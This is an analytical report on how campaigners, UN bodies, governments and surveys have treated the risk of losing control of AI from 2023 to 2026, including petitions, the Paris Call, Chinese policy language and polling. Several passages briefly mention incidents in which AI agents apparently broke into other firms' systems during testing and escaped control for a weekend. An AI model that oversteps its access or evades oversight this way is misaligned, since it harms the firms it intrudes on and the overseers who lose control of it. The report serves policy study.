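On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, according to the organisers' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that the first signatories included ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers later counted more than 300 prominent figures, among them 11 former heads of state and ministers.

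Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves governments to decide where to draw the lines. Its signatories warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, but it also lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations among the risks. A government could therefore agree to several red lines without dealing with misalignment.

In July 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named "red lines" as one of his priorities for AI, but he meant that AI must not entrench discrimination and that humans must make the decisions in justice, health care and policing. He may have borrowed the phrase from the campaign, though diplomats had used it long before. Governments have not reached the agreement the campaign wanted, and its deadline is less than four weeks away.

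The Future of Life Institute published a shorter and tougher text, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The word "controllably" ties the demand to loss of control more closely than anything in the 2023 extinction statement. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories by the day of the launch, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the number above 50,000. The signatories were politically mixed, including Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck as well as Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for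 a Prohibition*).

The signatories addressed no particular government and set no deadline. The Future of Life Institute cited worldwide press coverage as a sign of success, but coverage is only attention, the lowest rung of the outcome ladder. Eleven months later, politicians in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. There is no record that either bill took the idea from the Statement. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the American bill as a permanent ban, whereas the signatories wanted one that could end once its conditions were met. The Statement probably helped mainly by making the idea seem less eccentric. A senator who proposed a ban in 2026 could point to Nobel laureates and well-known figures from both American parties who had already asked for one.

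### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Neither petition led to the UN's two permanent bodies on AI. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, a month before the red lines call. The Assembly's stated aims were to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by Guterres's advisory body on AI.

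That body included people who worried about controlling AI, such as Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist who had told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. But most governments seem to have supported the panel for other reasons. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the speaker for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, stressed that these countries should be fairly included in governing AI. China's own delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue".

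The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

In July 2026 the panel warned every government that people lack reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems. It added that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Two of the panel's 40 members are from China, two from the United States and one from Russia. Members serve as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government, and they do not have to endorse every point. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, had both backed the red lines call, so sceptics can make the same complaint about the panel as about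 Bengio's role in the International AI Safety Report.

Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when he launched the report, and added, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. In his speech, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he drew three warnings from the panel's work, about speed, the concentration of power, and truth. He came closest to addressing loss of control in the warning about speed, when he said that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide".

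His most specific requests concerned other problems. He proposed a child safety pledge with three rules, a fund for computing power and skills in developing countries, and a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. For the most capable models, he asked only for common baselines and common methods of evaluating risk. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. Misalignment is now on the agenda of a body with 193 member countries, but many of them consider other problems on that agenda more urgent.

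### The company heads at the Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the foreign ministers and ambassadors. Altman told them, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

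Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what each speaker wanted:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share news of vulnerabilities and threats.
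- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to check one another's commitments, and common tests for loss of control and misuse.
- Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents had done, and argued for more open-source AI.

These requests were more practical than those in the petitions, and a government could start on several of them without a treaty. They overlap most on incident reporting, probably because July's break-ins had made the lack of it obvious.

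Delangue was the least alarmed of the four, although his company was the victim of the best-known incident. He thought powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. He also warned that science-fiction imagery frightened the public and should not drive decisions. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

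Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the warmest reply. He told the council that the company heads were saying governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. The executives can claim some credit for this public commitment because Miliband cited them. But ControlAI's supporters in Parliament had asked for G20 action earlier that month, and Miliband's government had been dealing with the incidents for weeks.

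Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. The United States can veto Security Council resolutions, so its opposition was enough to rule out binding action there.

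China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for development and security to carry equal weight, according to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua (2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing other countries to take sides. Russia's delegate agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said each state should decide how.

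The executives had weakened their case a little. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace less than two weeks earlier. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, thought the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of the global discussion but was still part of it.

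### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces a version signed by nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Early press reports gave six countries and ten companies, so some governments presumably joined late.

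The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still took part in the discussion.

The signatories were unusually direct about misalignment. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". At Bletchley in 2023, governments had used the vaguer phrase "unintended issues of control". But the group that signed in Paris was smaller than the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, and it included neither of the main AI powers, both of which had signed at Bletchley.

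The Paris Call creates no legal duties, deadlines or common limits on risk. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most useful promise in the text, since July's incidents happened during testing and development. Other promises have large exceptions. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Companies will comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise has little effect in countries without such standards. On sharing news of serious incidents, the signatories only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

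The French group CeSIA, which helped to lead the red lines call, fairly criticised the declaration for lacking teeth. But the declaration's drafters built on earlier appeals more openly than most, listing September's Security Council meeting among the efforts that had laid the groundwork. The company heads and Bengio can therefore claim a modest share of the credit, though France organised both events and would probably have sought some declaration without them.

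### Guterres sets a deadline

Two weeks later Guterres went to Barbados for a special summit on AI safety. On 23 November he urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

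Guterres asked for these measures before Altman and Amodei made much the same requests to the UN in September. In Geneva on 6 July, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". He repeated both phrases almost word for word to the Security Council on 24 November, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) shows. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, after he had spoken in Geneva. The incidents and the executives may have persuaded him to add a deadline, but they did not give him the idea of common baselines and methods.

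He won some support in Barbados. Mia Mottley, the prime minister, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's formal call to action, however, was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips, so that every country would have some computing power. For many of these governments, having too little AI is at least as pressing a problem as losing control of it, so an advocate who wants their votes will probably have to offer proposals on both.

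The deadline also falls after Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the member states, including the United States, which opposes strict regulation.

### Scientists who talk to Beijing

Chinese scientists recognized without foreign prompting that AI might escape human control. In 2018 the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading officials, on AI. In 2021 he and several colleagues published a paper on technical responses to the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Zeng Yi warned the Security Council three years before Altman and Amodei did.

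The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought such people together with their foreign counterparts. Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the dialogues with Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Between October 2023 and July 2025 the group met near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and issued a joint statement each time.

The Beijing statement of March 2024 was the most concrete. The scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. Three of the five red lines are about misalignment rather than misuse, a much higher share than in the 2025 petition. In Venice the group asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai it described loss of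 control as a catastrophic risk.

The statements could reach Chinese officials in several ways. According to the Financial Times, officials joined the scientists in Beijing and signalled tacit approval of their conclusions. The Shanghai meeting took place alongside the state-backed World AI Conference. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at it. Some participants were official advisers. Xue Lan, for example, who attended in Beijing, chairs the expert committee that wrote China's national ethics norms for AI.

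That last route is probably the most important and the hardest to trace. An adviser like Xue can raise a concern in a drafting meeting without mentioning a foreign statement, and may have held the concern before going to the dialogue. It is therefore safer to credit the dialogues with giving Chinese scientists allies and an agreed vocabulary than with persuading the Chinese government.

### How official language changed

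Chinese officials and state bodies have written about control for years, but what they mean by it has become more specific.

| Date | Speaker or text | Position on control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping to the Politburo | AI must be safe, reliable and controllable |
| September 2021 | National ethics norms | People may stop an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control |
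| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI must always remain under human control |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee | AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans |
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | Repeats the 2018 formula and calls for early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | Preventing loss of control becomes a guiding principle |
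| November 2026 | Essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints |

The early entries are weaker evidence of concern about losing control of AI than they look. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means free from dependence on foreign suppliers, and officials also worry about controlling what chatbots tell people. Xi's 2018 formula could cover both of these as well as loss of control. The 2021 norms are clearer because they concern the power to switch a system off. The 2024 framework leaves little doubt because it addresses AI seizing control, which is different from a chatbot saying something forbidden.

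The dates also limit how much can be credited to the international dialogues. The commitment to human control appeared in 2021, two years before the first meeting. The dialogues are more likely to have influenced the 2024 framework, which came six months after the Beijing statement and also mentions self-copying and power-seeking. However, ministers in Seoul had mentioned self-copying in May. The dialogues may have contributed to the framework's passage, but its drafters did not name their sources, so nobody outside the drafting committee can say how much.

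Chinese leaders have also used the warning with foreign audiences. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He was calling for governance in general, and his message also suited a government that wanted to appear responsible while the United States was turning away from regulation.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026) goes further than any of these. It warns of the signs of escape and also that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay appeared four months after American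 companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other firms' systems, which makes those incidents a likelier cause than any foreign campaign.

### From wording to policy

Officials and researchers in China look to texts like Qiushi to learn what they may safely discuss, so a new phrase there matters. A scientist who wants money to study loss of control can now cite the party's own journal, as can a ministry that wants to include the subject in a safety standard. The essay is therefore evidence that at least some senior people believe the risk is real. But Qiushi does not make law, and its editors can publish a warning even if the government has not decided to spend money, slow a company down or accept foreign inspectors.

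The government took a small step in that direction on 3 November, when the national economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). China has made a similar public commitment before. The cabinet put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. China's existing binding rules for chatbots deal mostly with content, personal data and registration. Better evidence of a change in policy would be a standard that requires developers to test whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself, and a regulator that delays a release because a model failed those tests.

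Chinese officials can also dismiss the same warning when it comes from an American company. After Amodei published his first essay in September, China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering. Two months later, Qiushi published concerns at least as grave as his.

The two positions do not quite contradict each other. Amodei has long argued for limiting China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese diplomats had reason to hear his call for a slower race as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The positions were also meant for different audiences, since the foreign ministry answers foreigners and Qiushi instructs party members. Still, the episode suggests that a warning from an American chief executive may do little good in Beijing, or even some harm, and that Chinese scientists are better placed to deliver it.

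As Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit in September, Bessent said that the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. This is at least a practical proposal. With it, neither side would have to trust the other's speeches, because each could see whether the other reported an incident when one occurred.

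## What policymakers believe and what changes their minds

Signatures, speeches and essays in party journals show what policymakers are willing to say in public. Their beliefs are harder to observe, and researchers have tried to measure them by questioning officials confidentially or by collecting their public statements. By mid-2026, many American national security specialists thought some loss of control over AI was fairly likely, though more of them worried about misuse. Few members of Congress had by then said much about superintelligence or its dangers.

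### Before and after ChatGPT

Many legislators wanted to regulate AI before campaigners started warning them about losing control of it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021. Of the 129 who answered, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the two parties hardly differed. When asked to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one that called the social and ethical risks of AI "a major concern" over the one that said they would not be too difficult to address.

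Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The statements did not mention control. The state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied from those years dealt with hiring, insurance prices, bail decisions and facial recognition, so a legislator worried about "social and ethical risks" was most likely thinking of bias or privacy.

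Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

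ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is the most likely cause of these changes. But the second survey ran in May and June 2023, just after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement, so the campaigners may have contributed a little. There is no clear sign that officials had come to share their concern about loss of control, which none of the study's key findings mentions. Most officials expected more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%). About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

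### What national security officials said in confidence

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) asked 111 practitioners and experts directly about losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and paid participants $150 each. Of those who took part, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and about one in six of this group had worked in or for Congress.

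Respondents answered the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in six days later, so the survey is a useful record of opinion just before the incidents.

Respondents put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at a median of 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or higher. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75% and clustering towards the two ends of that range.

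The Institute for Security and Technology then described this result inaccurately. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), presented the median probability as a share of respondents: "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years." The share who thought it more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half, so the press release may be roughly right by accident. According to Mauro's summary of the launch event, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili went further and called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, although half of them had put the chance at one in three or less.

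It is also unclear what respondents had in mind, because the report paraphrases the question and doesn't print the questionnaire. The report's wording, AI operating "outside human control", could cover an agent that escapes for a weekend, as OpenAI's agents arguably did that July. The press release adds "with no way to regain it", which is much closer to how Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control", a term they reserve for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

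The other answers fit the milder reading better. A majority put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. Someone who expected people to lose control of AI permanently would probably have given higher figures. Most respondents seem to have thought of losing control as likely enough to plan for but usually survivable, which is much less severe than what campaigners mean by it.

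The institute's most quoted figure is that 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they would accept. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both underlying questions, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for the risk and for their limit, so they may have thought the risk was slightly below what they could accept. The other 25 clearly thought it was too high. Of those asked for an acceptable level, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

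Respondents worried more about misuse than about loss of control. When they chose the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, and 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems, the listed threat closest to loss of control. Still, only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that was both general-purpose and highly autonomous, so many of those more worried about misuse evidently did not want that priority either.

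More than 93% of these people had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably includes too many people who see AI as an important issue. A junior diplomat or a member of the House agriculture committee would very likely have thought less about these issues.

### What members of Congress have said

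For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an analyst spent about $300 using AI models to assess what every member of Congress had said publicly about AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored them from 0 to 100 on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

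Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The analyst judged that roughly 20 of the others took AGI seriously and listed 21 names. Seven of those, six Republicans and one Democrat, were mainly concerned with beating China. The other 14, under 3% of Congress, seemed at least somewhat concerned about safety. One of them, Senator Mike Rounds, had talked about civilian technology being put to military or harmful use, which is not misalignment.

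A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the analyst's program used those probabilities to compute a weighted average of the possible scores. If GPT-4o gives equal probability to 90 and 30, for example, the member scores 60, the same as someone whose statements are consistently lukewarm. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it hides cases in which the member's meaning was unclear to the model.

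Mistakes can also occur earlier in the process. Claude may miss a remark at a local meeting, and the analyst found at least one small error in a quotation. The analyst also spot-checked some scores and found them reasonable but noisy. The length of the list depends on the analyst's cutoff, so another analyst might have listed 12 members or 40.

Even if every statement were scored perfectly, the scores might not show what members believe. A reader who worked in policy pointed out in a comment on the post that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that deals with it. Members' later actions offer a partial check. Six of the 14 listed members have put their names to bills or drafts on controlling advanced AI: Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu, Moran and Beyer. But so have Casar, Jacobs, Maloy, Schiff, Trahan and Obernolte, who were not on the list.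 The method seems to be good at finding members who are already outspoken but poor at finding those who could soon be persuaded, whom a campaigner most needs to find.

### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how people responded to hearing the warning at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions at the end.

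Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The shift looks large mostly because of the answer format. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

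The people who moved most were new to the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This should encourage anyone who briefs politicians, because most politicians are newcomers too. But the result rests on nine people out of fifteen. There was no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and everyone answered the second time immediately after hearing him. People who go to a talk with that title are also unusual. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. A legislator who starts at 5% and has little time to listen may react quite differently.

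Randomised experiments on the public avoid some of these problems, and one tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. But the public does not have to consider party leaders, donors or lobbyists, so even a good experiment is only a rough guide to how legislators would respond.

### Emails, lobbyists and professors

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with policymakers on AI, though not on misalignment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one version of the email. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank.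 All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. Offices in states with little experience with AI policy responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

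Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending the webinar. A click is evidence only of attention, although *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the stories as "persuasive". The percentages are also relative, so if three offices in a hundred would have clicked anyway, a 34% increase raises that to about four.

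Experimenters in other policy areas have often had to settle for similar measures, such as whether legislators opened an email or used certain words on social media. In one experiment on child maltreatment, mentioning local economic costs led more Democrats, but not more Republicans, to open the email.

Studies that look for changes in legislators' positions are more discouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, which found no effect of lobbying. This result may not apply to superintelligence, because many legislators have no view on it at all, whereas they often have settled views or party instructions on the bills in front of them. Still, it is another reason to interpret ControlAI's sign-up rate in Britain with care.

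Who gives a warning may matter as much as its content. Jacobson and colleagues compared two Colorado laws. In 2021, industry groups and civil rights groups argued over the use of AI in insurance, no academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed the bill, and some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the 2021 bill. The bills differed in too many ways to credit the academics alone. But in the survey, both parties ranked academics second among the people to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications, and Republicans ranked companies much higher than Democrats did.

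Jacobson and colleagues also think both parties can more easily act on problems that are new and loosely defined. Legislators agreed on transparency and on "risks" in general, then split over racial bias, on which they already had party positions. Misalignment has an advantage here because neither party is identified with it. The advantage may not last once legislators have a bill to argue over. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI to gentler oversight, but only 38% of Republicans did.

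Policymakers now also get advice from AI. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. About the same share named experts or web searches. Penta did not ask what chatbots had told them about the risks of AI, but advisers who brief a member should assume that an aide will check their claims with a chatbot.

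### Polls as an argument

Advocates bring polls to legislators who doubt the science, because those legislators still have to win elections. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) specialises in such polling. In *New Polling*, it describes its aim as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, lobbies Congress and employed Mark Beall, the witness who impressed the House committee on China in 2025.

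In February 2026 AIPI polled 3,969 likely voters, whom it described as "battleground voters", in eight states including Maine, Ohio and Georgia. A lobbyist can use such figures to talk to a senator about voters the senator needs. Good timing also makes polls more useful. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), another think tank, polled voters three times in 2025 on whether the federal government should override state AI laws, and published one result under the headline that Americans rejected including such an override in that year's defence bill "3-to-1".

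*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) illustrates what such polls can and cannot establish. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and published its full question wording. Between 59% and 78% of voters supported more oversight across eight versions of the question. Their answers on whether to stop developing more powerful AI depended almost entirely on the choices offered.

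| What voters were choosing between | For stopping | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The ban was to last until research proved such systems safe, which is not very different from the first statement. A campaigner for the Sanders-Casar bill could accurately quote 82% or 63% from the same survey, and an opponent could accurately quote 21%. AIPI itself interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a demand for a ban, which seems right.

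Another problem with the first row, common to agree-or-disagree questions, is that people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody gives them the case against it. Another AIPI statement, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, got 84% agreement. But it combines two claims, and someone who just wants Congress to look into the issue could agree without worrying much about losing control.

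Sponsors influence poll results mainly through how they describe the options. AIPI described mandatory standards as protection against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, while its "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An industry group would have written both differently. But AIPI also tested milder alternatives, and required government review of the most capable models still beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

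Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit people. AIPI used online panels that anyone can join, so its 4.2-point margin of error does not account for differences between people who join panels and other voters. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a panel recruited by random selection, which is slower and more expensive but reduces this problem. AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers, though YouGov also relies on volunteers.

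Other pollsters' results suggest caution about two of AIPI's headline findings. AIPI found 56% of voters more concerned than excited about AI. When YouGov (2026) let Americans pick several feelings that spring, 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious", a word that AIPI had not offered. AIPI also called partisan differences "negligible", and found 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour of coordinating safety standards with allies. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. The Fox News result is more useful to a senator deciding whether to support a treaty on superintelligence, because the treaty's opponents would offer voters the alternative of acting independently.

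It is less clear that public opinion moves legislators on this subject. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* compared what the American public and federal policymakers had said about AI over time. Policymakers paid more attention to AI after the public talked more about its economic side, but not after the public talked about its ethics. If policymakers respond to warnings about losing control of AI as they do to ethical concerns, a large majority in a poll may have little effect until voters connect the danger with their jobs or bills.

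Polls do not bind policymakers. Institute for Family Studies polls in June, September and November 2025 found overwhelming opposition in both parties to overriding state AI laws. President Trump issued an order against those laws in December anyway.

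## Whether raising the alarm backfires

A warning backfires if it makes the danger worse or makes it politically harder to reduce, and this can happen even when the warning persuades its audience. Since 2023 critics have said that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from the problems AI already causes, speeds up the race to build powerful systems, discredits the people who give the warning, leaves the public feeling helpless and gives governments an excuse for bad policy. The claim about racing has the best evidence, though most of that evidence predates ChatGPT.

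### Distraction from present harms

Warnings about extinction may divert legislators' time and foundations' money from problems such as biased hiring software or fake pornography. In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They added that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) replied to Nature's editors that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway.

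Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans online in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. In the first round, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later rounds, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

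| Effect of reading about existential risk | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, only the two effects in the first row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was the −0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger June sample.

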